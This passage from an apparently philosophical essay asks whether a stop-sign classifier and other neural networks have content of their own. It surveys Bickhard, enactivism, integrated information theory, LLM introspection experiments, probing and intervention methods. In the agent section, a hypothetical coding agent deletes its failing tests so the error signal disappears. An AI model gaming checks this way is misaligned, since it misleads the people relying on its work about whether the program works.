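For Bickhard, this concession would be fatal, because he thinks an observer's description can't give a system content of its own. His argument in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* starts from Morse code. Three dots represent the letter S only because they stand in for it, so their content comes from the letter, which must already have content. This chain of stand-ins has to end somewhere, and at the lowest level a code could only represent "whatever it represents", which gives it no content.

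Bickhard thinks scientists hide this problem when they say that activity in a frog's brain encodes a pattern of light. The scientist notices that the activity and the light occur together and treats the activity as a code for the light, but the frog has no access to that correspondence. Bickhard calls this an "observer semantics" and groups it with the semantics that users and designers give to computer symbols. Correspondences alone are common, since every law of nature produces them. In *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content*, he makes the same criticism of neural networks, arguing that training creates correspondences between activations and categories, but only designers, users and observers know about them.

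On a common view, a representation must be able to be wrong. Bickhard's remedy, in *Interaction and Representation*, is to require also that the system itself be able to detect the error. Historical theories fail this test, because a frog that snaps at a pebble can't compare its present state with its evolutionary history. Fodor's asymmetric dependence fails it too. Suppose a poison triggers a cell's receptor because it resembles the molecule that normally does so. The poison's effect depends on the normal molecule's effect and not the reverse, as Fodor's account requires, but Bickhard considers this only a malfunction, not a false representation.

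In Bickhard's account, representation begins with a choice of actions. A frog that sees a fly can flick its tongue and eat, but if it also sees the shadow of a hawk, it will probably jump into the water. To choose, it needs an internal indication of which actions are possible and which internal state should follow each. If it flicks its tongue and the expected state doesn't follow, the failure occurs inside the frog and can change what it does next. The expected state will follow only if the surroundings have certain properties, and these are the truth conditions of the indication. The frog doesn't have to represent them separately. Bickhard says the expected outcome must be an internal state because an external one would itself need to be represented, which would make the account circular.

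The stop-sign detector fails this test because it turns a photograph into a number in a single pass, does not act on the street, and has no later state that could fail to occur. By Bickhard's criterion, it is neither right about the 392 stop signs nor wrong about the 96 shop signs.

Now suppose that after each firing, the car slows down, zooms in and tries to read the letters STOP. If it doesn't find them, it cancels the braking. Of the 392 firings at stop signs, it confirms 385 and cancels 7 because the letters are worn. Of the other 101 firings, all false alarms, it catches and cancels 99 without anyone's help and confirms 2. It catches none of the 8 missed stop signs, because it checks only after a firing.

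The check also affects the content, which now looks more like "sign that reads STOP" than "red octagon". If the engineers had made the car look again for a red octagon instead, it would have confirmed the shop signs. Detectable error can separate two contents only if the system's own checks give different results for them.

Bickhard's criterion is probably too strict as a condition on all content. A heart can fail without detecting its failure, and he gives no clear reason why a representation can't be wrong without the system detecting it. A correspondence could also fix the content of the frog's representation without the frog knowing about it, since people think about cats without knowing what makes their thoughts refer to cats. His argument about learning is more convincing. If a system can't detect its mistakes, it can't learn from them, and whatever it seems to learn must come from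 its design.

### Whether the training loss counts

During training, a measured error changed the detector's weights. If we count the training program as part of the system, that error was inside the system and affected what it did next, as Bickhard requires.

However, the program calculated the error by comparing the output with an annotator's label. If the annotator labels a shop sign "stop sign" by mistake, the program registers an error when the network correctly reports no stop sign. The program detects only disagreement with the label. The annotator has already done the comparison with the world, so this is close to what Bickhard calls pre-designed learning. A child who learns the word "robin" also depends on correction, but she can later walk up to a bird she has called a robin and find out for herself that it isn't one.

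A network that learns to predict the next frame of a video has a better claim to content fixed by what is available to the system itself. If it predicts that the octagon ahead will show the letters STOP as the car approaches, and the letters never appear, the correction comes from the camera, without anyone's label. But if the engineers stop calculating the error after training, the network can no longer detect its errors and is in the same position as the detector.

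### Agents that act, check and retry

Many AI agents of 2025 and 2026 keep checking their work after training. A coding agent, for example, uses a language model to edit a program, runs tests, reads that two of them failed, and edits the program again. The model's weights stay the same, but the failure message becomes part of its input and changes what it does next. The agent has several possible actions, an expected result and a failure that affects its further processing, so it appears to meet Bickhard's functional conditions.

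He might object that the failure reaches the agent as text, which is an encoding and must get its content from somewhere else. A defender can answer that the message changes the model's activations and its next action whatever the words mean, and that this is all the criterion requires.

What the agent is checking matters more. If it makes the tests pass by deleting the two that failed, the error signal disappears, but the program is still broken. The agent can detect that a test has failed without detecting that the program doesn't do its job. So the condition holds for the agent's expectations about its tests, but not automatically for every concept it uses. Similarly, the car that reads letters can detect the error, but the stop-sign detector inside it still can't.

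Enactivists, who build on the work of the biologist Francisco Varela, would require more than a loop of this kind. They hold that things have meaning only for a system with needs of its own. Sugar is food for a bacterium because the bacterium needs energy to survive, not because of the molecule alone. A coding agent doesn't stop existing when its tests fail, and it is the people who run it who want the program. Searle also ties a system's own content to biology, though for different reasons.

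A robot that returns to its charger when its battery runs low seems to have a need. Enactivists can reply that engineers gave it that goal and could as easily have built a robot that drains its battery. An organism, they can add, constantly rebuilds the body that has the need. Since evolution gave organisms their needs too, the enactivist argument depends mostly on this constant rebuilding.

The enactive appeal to survival more plausibly explains why things matter to a system than what its states are about. People have true and false thoughts about prime numbers, for example, even though prime numbers rarely affect their survival. On the enactive view, the detector's firing has no content of its own, so "stop sign" and "red octagon" are both outsiders' descriptions.

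### Meaning in a system's causal structure

Integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness, identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects among the parts of a physical system. It does not require the system to have needs or to check on the world. *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (Mayner, Juel and Tononi, 2024) extends the theory to meaning, holding that what an experience means to its subject is the same as what it feels like. On this view, a stimulus only triggers the system's state, and the system's internal connections supply the meaning.

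The relevant structure consists of distinctions and relations. A distinction is a group of units together with the cause and effect that the group's present state specifies within the system. A relation is an overlap between such causes and effects. The system must be irreducible, meaning that it has more causal power as a whole than its separate parts have, and it must be more irreducible than any other set of units that overlaps with it.

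Mayner and colleagues illustrate this with two simulated networks, B1 and B2, each with 13 units that are either on or off. Eight units copy the eight positions of a sensory strip. Another four each detect certain patterns in five neighbouring positions, and the last unit comes on when any of those four does. In B1 the four respond to 01110, 01100 and 00110, which the researchers call "segments". In B2 they respond to 01110 and 00100, which the researchers call "centered odds".

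Given a strip containing 01110, both networks settle into the same pattern of activity. Their calculated structures still differ, because the four pattern units would respond differently to other inputs. The researchers conclude that a pattern of activity has no meaning by itself, and that B1 interprets the input as a segment and B2 as a centered odd.

They also argue that a state can have meaning without referring to anything. In one simulated environment, a process produces segments three units long. In a second, all segments are two units long, but they sometimes overlap and look like a single three-unit segment. The third is pure noise. When 01110 appears, B1 can enter the same state in all three environments, and according to the theory that state has the same meaning in each, although only the first contains anything that produces three-unit segments.

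To measure how far a stimulus brought about a state, Mayner and colleagues use a triggering coefficient:

t = log₂(p/q) / log₂(1/q)

Here p is the probability of the state given the stimulus, and q is its average probability over all possible stimuli. In one of their examples, the stimulus roughly doubles the probability that B1's top unit is on, which gives t = 0.83. They count every possible stimulus equally, however often it occurs, so the coefficient avoids the objection about frequencies that Eliasmith faces. That works for a strip with 256 possible states. For a camera, almost all possible arrays of pixels are noise with no sign in them, and it is hard to see why these should count as much as the arrays that do contain a sign.

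B1 and B2 differ in a similar way to the two trained versions of the two-input unit, only one of which fires at an octagon without letters. It is reasonable to say that these two versions treat the same stop sign differently, even in a town with no shop signs. But an engineer can discover this difference by showing each version a blank octagon, so she doesn't need a theory of consciousness to explain it.

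The theory wouldn't give the stop-sign detector any meaning in any case, because signals in an ordinary classifier run only from input to output, and such a network has no integrated information. B1 and B2 also have sideways and backward connections, but even their results are provisional. The complete calculation is infeasible for 13 units, so the researchers computed only part of each structure and assumed that the networks were irreducible enough to qualify.

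The theory has many critics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates, doing nothing intelligent, would have more integrated information than a human brain. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, which most people find hard to believe. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues pointed out that a network without feedback can reproduce the inputs and outputs of one with feedback, so no experiment on behaviour could confirm that feedback matters to consciousness. In 2023 more than 100 researchers called the theory pseudoscience in an open letter, although some other critics thought this went too far.

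As an account of content, it also lacks a standard of error. B1's state means the same whether B1 is shown noise or a real segment, and nothing inside B1 makes either case a mistake. Mayner and colleagues allow that a percept can represent a feature of the environment, but somebody has to compare the two from outside to find out whether it does.

### Asking the system

Unlike the stop-sign detector, a language model can answer questions about itself. If a model could examine one of its states and report what the state was about, we might be able to settle the matter by asking it. But models learn from texts full of people describing their thoughts, so a convincing answer may have nothing to do with the model's actual state.

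In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) describes experiments, first reported by Anthropic in 2025, in which he put a known state into Claude models. To get an activation pattern for each of 50 random words, he prompted the model with "Tell me about" and the word, recorded the activations, and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, asked whether it detected one, and added a pattern to its activations while it answered. A trial counted as a success if the answer was coherent, reported an injected thought, and named the right concept. The report also had to come before the first use of the word, since otherwise the model might have inferred the concept from its own output.

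Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the models in public use claimed to detect one. Two further controls make a simple explanation less likely:

- The injections might have made the model say yes to anything. Lindsey repeated them with unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often.
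- Any disturbance might have been enough. Random patterns needed a greater strength to have any effect, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

Many failures were odd. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model once denied having an injected thought but added that the ocean remained calm. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable. He also requires that a report draw on an internal representation of the state rather than translate the state directly into words, and he says he has only indirect evidence that this happens.

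Later experiments partly confirmed the results. Controls mattered a great deal in small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injection into Llama-3.1-8B made the model more likely to answer "yes" regardless of the question. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (*Latent Introspection*, 2026) raised detection in a larger model from 0.3% to 39.9% by first showing the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

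Detecting an injected concept is much easier than naming it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections but named only 13.9% of the concepts. Of its 4,733 wrong names, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice something unusual without reliable access to what it is. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) likewise traces detection and naming to largely different parts of a network. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found some evidence that a model can tell which concept was injected. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had injected, out of a possible 3.17 (log₂ 9). Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection may simply have made the right word more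 likely.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even detecting an injected concept shows much. They added trials with no injection, in which they prompted the model with the claim that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections, and failed to tell the two apart when offered both as answers. Both models may have been reacting to anything unusual. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a harder task to meet this objection. They kept the text fixed, injected a concept at one of ten positions and asked the model which one. Three models averaged between 44% and 66%, where chance was 10%. Sensitivity to an unusual prompt can't explain this, because the prompt was the same every time, so the models were at least detecting where the change had occurred.

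### Why access does not settle content

Suppose future models name every injected concept correctly. Lindsey calls a pattern "bread" because he obtained it from a prompt containing the word "bread". If the model then answers "bread", this shows that the pattern can lead to the word, but not whether the pattern is about bread, the word, or the kind of text in which the word occurs.

The same problem remains even with better evidence that a system has access to its own states. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model to choose products for fictitious characters with hidden preferences. Early in training, its choices followed the preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions of those preferences hardly matched its choices (0.25). Later these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model on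 descriptions. The researchers also found that models with accurate descriptions used more similar internal components for choosing and describing. This is good evidence that the descriptions depend on the internal state that produces the choices. But a description of how much weight the model gives to an attribute such as noise presupposes that the attribute is noise.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to meeting Bickhard's demand for detectable error. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation, and Claude later disowned it as an accident. When he also injected the matching pattern beforehand, Claude accepted the word as intended. Claude was apparently checking its output against its own earlier state. A stop-sign detector with a similar check could detect that it had printed "stop sign" while the relevant unit was inactive, but not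 that the unit had responded to a shop sign.

The engineers could even give the detector a perfect report of its own state by adding an output that reads the unit and prints "my stop-sign unit is active" whenever it is. The report is always right about the unit's activity and depends only on that, so it is the same for a stop sign and for the 96 shop signs. It would be just as accurate about the activity if the engineers changed the words to "my red-octagon unit is active". Singh and colleagues make the related point that a state can vary with another state without being about it.

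People are in a similar position. The woman who believes she has arthritis in her thigh can say without hesitation which thought she is having, but on the social externalist view, she still has to ask a doctor what arthritis is.

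## Testing which feature the classifier responds to and uses

Even when a detector prints "my stop-sign unit is active," an engineer has to experiment to find out what activates the unit, and she needs to know what kind of result she is looking for. Baker and colleagues distinguish four properties that researchers have in mind when they call an internal state a representation. The state carries information about a feature of the world if the two vary together. The information is useful if it bears on the system's goals. It has a usable format if a later stage of the system could extract it. The system uses the information if the state affects what the system does.

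A state can have some of these properties without the others. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them much further before a simple readout could identify it. A rat in a maze may have a state that varies with the texture of the walls. This state doesn't help the rat find the exit, but it would help if the rat wanted to climb out. An experiment can measure usefulness only after someone has specified what the task is and whose task it is. For Baker and colleagues, the user of a state is whatever process takes the state as input and performs the task. The user of the stop-sign detector could be a later layer, the whole car, or an engineer who reads the unit for her own purposes.

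### Changing the inputs

The easiest test is to change the photographs without changing the network. Suppose the engineers take 100 photographs of stop signs, edit each one in several ways, and count how often the detector fires. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.

| Edit | Detector fires (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 98 |
| Letters painted over in red | 97 |
| Sign recoloured green | 4 |
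| Outline changed to a circle, colour kept | 9 |
| Everything hidden except one red corner | 12 |
| Sign moved to a picture of a living room | 95 |

The letters and the street make almost no difference to the classifier's output. Red alone, the octagonal outline alone, and a patch of red next to a certain angle are each rarely enough for a positive classification. The original 1,000 photographs could not rule out the last of these. The results support "red octagon" over the alternatives tested, but the classifier could still be using a feature that nobody thought to test.

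Changing a sign's colour on a computer can also mislead, because it leaves traces, such as unnaturally smooth patches, that the detector may be reacting to. A careful engineer therefore also digitally repaints some signs in their original red and checks that the detector still detects them. Baker and colleagues describe a similar limit in work on frogs. Frogs hunt cardboard cutouts that share only a worm's general shape and movement, which suggests that frogs use only those features to find prey. The inference fails if cardboard and real worms trigger different mechanisms.

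Moving the sign to a living room tests whether the classifier relies on the background, which is a common kind of failure. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, mentions a network that separated huskies from wolves by the snow behind them. In an older, often repeated story, a military network seemed to find tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Nobody has traced that story to a documented experiment.

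Medicine has better-documented cases. John Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of those from the other. The network's score was the probability that it would rank a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third. Ranking the X-rays only by which of the two systems they came from scored 0.861, and a network could identify the system almost without error. A network could therefore score well by identifying the hospital system, though this doesn't prove how much the pneumonia network relied on it.

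In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Brandon Hill and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The networks scored 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The knee itself presumably doesn't show what a person drinks, but an X-ray also carries traces of the patient and the clinic that correlate with diet.

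### Shortcuts and non-robust features

Researchers call such features shortcuts, a term that reflects what people want from the classifier. Belonging to the first hospital system was correlated with pneumonia in Zech's data, and an administrator ordering antibiotics for both systems would be right to use it. It was a shortcut only because doctors wanted to find diseased lungs in hospitals that the training data did not cover. During training, using the hospital system as a feature reduced the classifier's error just as using a shadow on the lung did.

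Adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered slightly to change a network's answer, raise the same issue. In a well-known case, noise too faint for people to see made a network classify a panda as a gibbon. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) tested an alternative to the possible conclusion that the network had learned nothing real about pandas.

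"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment with small photographs in ten categories, such as cats, dogs and ships. For each photograph, the researchers picked a category at random, altered the pixels very slightly until an already trained network gave that answer, and changed the label to match. A photograph that still looked like a dog to a person might therefore have the label "cat". They trained a new network on only these photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with ordinary labels. It got about 63% right, compared with 10% for guessing and about 95% for a network trained normally.

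In a stricter version, all images in a category, such as dogs, received the same wrong label. A network that had learned from the visible animals would have given the wrong answer every time. The new network was still right about 44% of the time. The faint patterns must therefore also occur in ordinary photographs and correlate with the categories there.

Ilyas and colleagues called such patterns non-robust features, because tiny changes can remove or reverse them. But "tiny" means too small for people to notice or care about. An animal with sharper eyes might find the patterns as obvious as people find ears and tails. The error about the panda is still an error when judged by the labels, since any annotator would have written "panda". The experiment only undermines the inference that if people can't see what the network responds to, it must be responding to nothing that matters.

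Freiesleben sorts the features a classifier might use partly by whether people use them too. A network separating sweaters from shoes could use their defining shapes, other cues people use (such as shoelaces), reliable cues people don't use (such as a fine texture typical of sweaters), or accidents of the dataset (such as a background). The boundary between the cues people use and those they don't depends entirely on people. Whether a cue is an accident also depends on whether it still goes with sweaters outside the dataset, but someone has to choose which other settings count. Freiesleben thinks networks use all these kinds of features. He argues that they can't rely only on accidents, because engineers regularly adapt a network trained for one task to another with little new data.

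### What a probe can read

Editing photographs shows what a network's output depends on, but not what happens inside the network. To study that, engineers often use a probe, a small classifier that takes another network's internal states as input. *On the Performance of Concept Probing* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite, 2025) describes the procedure. The engineer runs photographs through the network, records the activations of some units, and labels each record by whether the photograph shows the concept of interest. Without changing the network, she trains the probe to predict these labels from the activations, then tests it on photographs not used in training.

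One of the networks they probed classifies 43 types of German traffic sign. The probes' labels come from a description of each type's visible parts. A stop sign, for example, has an octagonal shape, a red background and a white "stop" symbol. The researchers also measured how well a simple linear model could predict such concepts directly from the images, and for the traffic signs it was right 84% of the time. If a probe predicted "red" from a hidden layer with 84% accuracy, an engineer would therefore learn nothing about what the network had added, because a linear model could do as well from the pixels alone.

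A probe can succeed by using a network's states differently from how the network uses them. For example, suppose a late layer of the stop-sign detector has only two units, with activations h₁ and h₂, and the detector fires if h₁ + h₂ is above 1. An engineer trains a probe to find the letters STOP, and it learns the rule that the letters are present if h₁ − h₂ is above 0.1.

| Photograph | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ (detector) | h₁ − h₂ (probe) |
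|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Red octagonal shop sign | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Tree | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The probe separates stop signs from shop signs perfectly, but the detector currently ignores the difference and fires at both. The information is there in about as usable a format as possible, and the engineers could repair the detector by giving it an output that also takes the difference into account. The probe's success shows that an observer can extract the difference, but it doesn't show that the detector distinguishes stop signs from shop signs.

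A powerful probe makes this worse. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that activations preserve most of the input, so a flexible enough probe may learn the task even if the network has not. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to detect this. They worked with words, but the same method can be applied to signs. Suppose the engineer has many photographs of each of 200 signs, and she tosses a coin for each sign to label all its photographs "heads" or "tails". Nothing about a sign's appearance explains its label, so a probe can do better than chance on new photographs of the same signs only by memorising the signs' labels. If a simple probe gets 95% on the letters and 55% on the coin tosses, the gap of 40 points is evidence that the layer makes the letters easy to read. If a larger probe gets 97% and 93%, most of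 its accuracy on the letters may come from what the probe learned in training rather than from how the layer represents them.

An engineer can use control tasks to judge how much to trust a probe, but not to learn whether the network uses what the probe finds. A probe's failure doesn't show that the information is missing, though *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports that researchers often interpret it that way. Baker and colleagues point out that such a test always combines a guess about what information is present with a guess about its format. A linear probe may fail where a slightly more complex one would succeed.

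### Whose concept the probe has found

A probe learns its concept from examples, and examples can fit more than one concept. Freiesleben describes a set of pictures in which basketballs are the only orange things. A researcher who uses these pictures to find the network's "basketball" direction may find "orange" instead. With the original training photographs, a probe for "stop sign" and a probe for "red octagon" would be identical, like Ann's and Ben's networks. The engineer could separate them by adding photographs of shop signs, but she would have to know in advance which concepts might be confused.

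Other methods start from the unit instead of the concept. In network dissection, researchers compare the part of an image that activates a unit with the parts that people or software have marked as "wheel", "grass" and so on. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, objects that this can only find concepts on the researchers' list, and the best match may still be wrong. Looking at the active regions doesn't help much, because the same region fits many descriptions. He suggests that where people see a plane, the network may be detecting "a shiny tube with horizontal bars".

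Freiesleben also doubts that the matches are close enough to mean much. The usual score divides the area where the unit's activity and the marked region overlap by the total area they cover. If a unit responds to 60 squares of an image, a stop sign fills 50, and the two share 10, the score is 10 / (60 + 50 − 10) = 10%. The method originally required a score of only 4% to credit a unit with a concept, and even the best units its developers displayed reached only about 30%. In one network, as many as 37 units counted as "airplane" units.

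Freiesleben says that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept applies, and if removing or altering it removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. When researchers removed units that seemed to stand for something, the network lost on average only about 8% of its performance on the affected category, though in one extreme case it lost 50%. Freiesleben infers that a network could probably still recognise most airplanes with all 37 airplane units removed. He is guessing here, and we would also expect small losses if many units contributed to the same function and those that remained could still perform it. His evidence counts against the view that each concept has its own unit, but much less against the view that concepts are spread over groups of units.

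The result also varies between networks. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model built so that only a few units are active at a time. For scoring, another model read the texts that most activated a unit, described what they had in common, and used only that description to predict which of 20 further texts would activate the unit. For 100 random units, the predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% in an ordinary network of the same width and 56.5% in a small one. Guessing would give 50%. Single units can therefore match short descriptions in human terms quite well if the network is designed for it. The score measures only when a unit is active, which is the first of Freiesleben's two requirements.

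### Sparse autoencoders and untrained networks

When a network's single units are hard to describe, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reproduce a layer's activations by combining a few patterns from a very large set. They hope each pattern will correspond to one intelligible feature, even though the original units don't. The number and detail of the patterns depend partly on settings the researchers choose. A larger set might contain separate patterns for stop signs by day and by night, where a smaller set has one pattern for both. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that this dependence need not be a defect, because a network may have no single true division into parts. Different divisions may suit different purposes, as biologists study both cells and organs.

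Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report a more worrying problem in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to about 7 billion weights, and on copies of them with random weights, which had learned nothing. Another language model described each pattern the autoencoders found and tested the description on new text. In the largest model, the descriptions were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained original. The scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced the model's input with noise, so the method itself was not at fault.

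Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure comes from the text. Any particular word is rare, and a random network may preserve or even sharpen this sparsity, so a sparse autoencoder can find a pattern that is active for "ocean" in a network that has never learned anything about oceans. They did find that patterns in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, whereas most patterns in the random copies stayed tied to one word or a few. The usual scores miss this difference. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was also larger for smaller models. An accurate description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that training produced it, and an engineer who finds a "red octagon" pattern in the detector should look for one in an untrained copy before drawing conclusions from it.

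### Changing the inside

To find out whether the network uses a state, engineers change the state and watch the output. They run a photograph through the first layers and record the activations at the layer of interest. They alter these activations to remove or replace one piece of information, run the remaining layers from the altered values, and compare the output with the original. Then they repeat this with random alterations of the same size to check whether any disturbance that large would have had the same effect. The concept injections into Claude models were experiments of this general kind.

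In the two-unit layer, this test shows that the detector uses the sum of h₁ and h₂ and not their difference. For the stop sign, h₁ = 0.9 and h₂ = 0.7. To remove the information about the letters, the engineer replaces both values with their average, 0.8. The difference is now 0, so the probe can no longer find the letters, but the sum is still 1.6 and the detector fires as before. To remove the information about the red octagon instead, she subtracts 0.7 from both original values, which gives 0.2 and 0. The difference is still 0.2, so the probe still finds the letters, but the sum has fallen to 0.2, the same as for a tree, and the detector stops firing.

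Harding builds on this idea to propose a general test. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. A successful probe shows that the pattern meets the first criterion. To test the second, Harding requires altering the pattern so that the property is harder to read from it while other information stays intact. If the system's output then gets worse, the system was using the information about the property.

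Both halves of the requirement are hard to meet. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers use the activations, so the alteration has to make every probe that could plausibly resemble those layers fail. The engineer can check only a limited number of other properties, so if her change to the letters also disturbed the colour, she might miss this and attribute the colour's effect to the letters. Harding adds that the alteration may push the activations to values they never normally have, or that later layers may compensate for it. For these reasons, she treats representation as a matter of degree. She also accepts that if two properties are so closely linked that nobody can change one without changing the other, it may be indeterminate which one the network represents.

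One shortcut is to copy the activations from a second photograph that differs only in the property of interest, such as one of an otherwise identical street with a green sign. Harding points out that this assumes the network got the second photograph right, which is often what is in doubt.

### Testing for misrepresentation

To test Harding's third criterion, an engineer changes the activations so that probes read the property's true value from them, and leaves the rest alone. If the output improves, the original activations misrepresented the property. In Harding's example, a language model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. If the model represented "waltzes" as a verb, altering the activations until probes read "noun" should make it more likely to accept the sentence.

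The test works well for the white octagon lit by the setting sun, which activates the hidden unit for red. When the engineer lowers the unit's activity to its level for white things, the detector stops firing. The road authority and the paint manufacturer would both call this an improvement, since there is neither a stop sign nor a red octagon, and the unit misrepresented the colour by either standard.

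Suppose Harding asks whether a later unit misrepresents a red shop sign as a stop sign. She lowers the unit's activity to match the true value, "not a stop sign", and the detector stops firing. This improves the output for the road authority, which has one fewer false alarm, but worsens it for the manufacturer, which wanted to count the sign. The result therefore counts as a misrepresentation only by the road authority's standard. Someone has to specify the true label and the measure of a good output before running Harding's test, and she says that she takes the task as given.

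*Representation in large language models* (2025) criticises this dependence on tasks because it makes claims about what a system represents less general and therefore less explanatory. The paper also drops misrepresentation as a criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains a success or failure by itself. An engineer then no longer has to choose a standard before testing, but only the criteria of information and use remain. In photographs without shop signs, the detector's state meets both for "stop sign" as well as for "red octagon".

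Baker and colleagues add another possible diagnosis, misuse. Someone wearing glasses that shift the image sideways will reach to the wrong side of a cup, although her visual system still has nearly all the information about the cup's position. The two-unit layer has a similar problem. Its values for a shop sign correctly show that the letters are missing, but the output doesn't use that information. An engineer who holds the detector to the road authority's standard could say that the early layers worked correctly and the last step failed to use their results. She then knows which weights to correct, which she could not have learned from the 96 false alarms alone.

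### From active units to propositions

Finding states for "red" and "octagon" doesn't show that a system represents anything as being the case. Chalmers (2025) makes this distinction between concepts and propositions in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. A system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew the whole proposition, we would still need to know whether the system treats it as a fact, a goal or a supposition. Similarly, the detector's output in a car could mean "there is a stop sign ahead" or "stop here". Chalmers accepts talk of representations and goals in simple systems, such as a thermostat, in a loose sense that doesn't require a mind.

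A classifier also has to represent which concepts apply to the same object. Suppose a photograph shows a red van beside a white octagonal clock. The units for red and for octagon are both active, and if a later unit fires whenever both are, the classifier will detect a red octagon that isn't there. Separate probes for the two concepts would not reveal the error, because the photograph does contain something red and something octagonal. Chalmers discusses work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues that addresses this problem in language models. They train one probe for names, another for countries, and a third for which name goes with which country, so that they can recover a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy".

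Chalmers thinks researchers need principles about what fixes content to get from activations to propositions, and he finds two that most philosophical theories share in some form. According to the information principle, what a state represents depends on what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. According to the use principle, it depends on the state's later effects. Researchers apply the first principle with probes and the second with interventions. In his best example, which combines the two, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play Othello and found that a probe could read from its activations whether there was a black piece on a given square. They then altered the activations until the probe's output was "white", and the network made moves that suited a white piece on that square.

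Researchers who rely on use alone can overestimate what they have found. In one study, researchers altered a middle layer of a language model so that it output text placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome and even recommending a flight there to see it. But when they prompted the same model to name a tower in Rome, its output didn't mention the Eiffel Tower. Chalmers concludes that the method had not located a robust representation of the tower's position.

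He doesn't claim that the two principles together are enough. Information seems to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use leaves many cases indeterminate. The stop-sign detector is a case of perception, where information should work best, but somebody still has to specify "the relevant conditions" because the training photographs fit both contents equally well.

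### Whether human words fit

All these tests need a human description to start from, such as the edit "recoloured green", the label "letters" or the proposition "black piece on e4". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that such words can hide as much as they reveal. They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit whose activity correlated fairly well with whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues think the name encourages people to assume that the unit's activity matches their own judgement of sentiment in cases nobody has checked. They would give it a new name, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that the match is only partial.

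Some evidence suggests that machines can have concepts that people lack but could acquire. Researchers extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model's vocabulary without changing its weights. One of these words stands for the model's own notion of a good answer, and researchers can use it in a prompt to find out what kind of answer the model rates highly.

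A critic could reply that people don't need a new word because a long enough description in existing words would do. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but find it impractical, like describing a house every time one wanted to mention it. Either way, introducing a new word doesn't determine what the stop-sign detector represents. Calling its state "stop-sign-M" usefully avoids assuming that it matches the human concept. But to judge whether the detector was wrong about the shop sign, we need to know whether shop signs fall under "stop-sign-M". If they do simply because the detector fired, the new word means "whatever makes the detector fire".

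Some also hope that agreement between machines could replace the human standard. If many networks with different designs and training data organise their inputs in the same way, perhaps they have all learned the real structure of the world, and their states are about that structure. Supporters of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, measure agreement by checking whether two networks represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. Both might, for example, represent a stop sign and a shop sign as nearly the same, and a tree as very different from either. They report that agreement grows as models get larger and better.

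Landau and Keren reply that this can't show what the states are about. Two networks that treat stop signs and shop signs alike may both represent red octagons correctly, or they may both make the same mistake about stop signs. The disjunction problem applies to two correlated networks as much as to one. Ann's and Ben's networks agree perfectly, yet they differ in content according to some historical theories.

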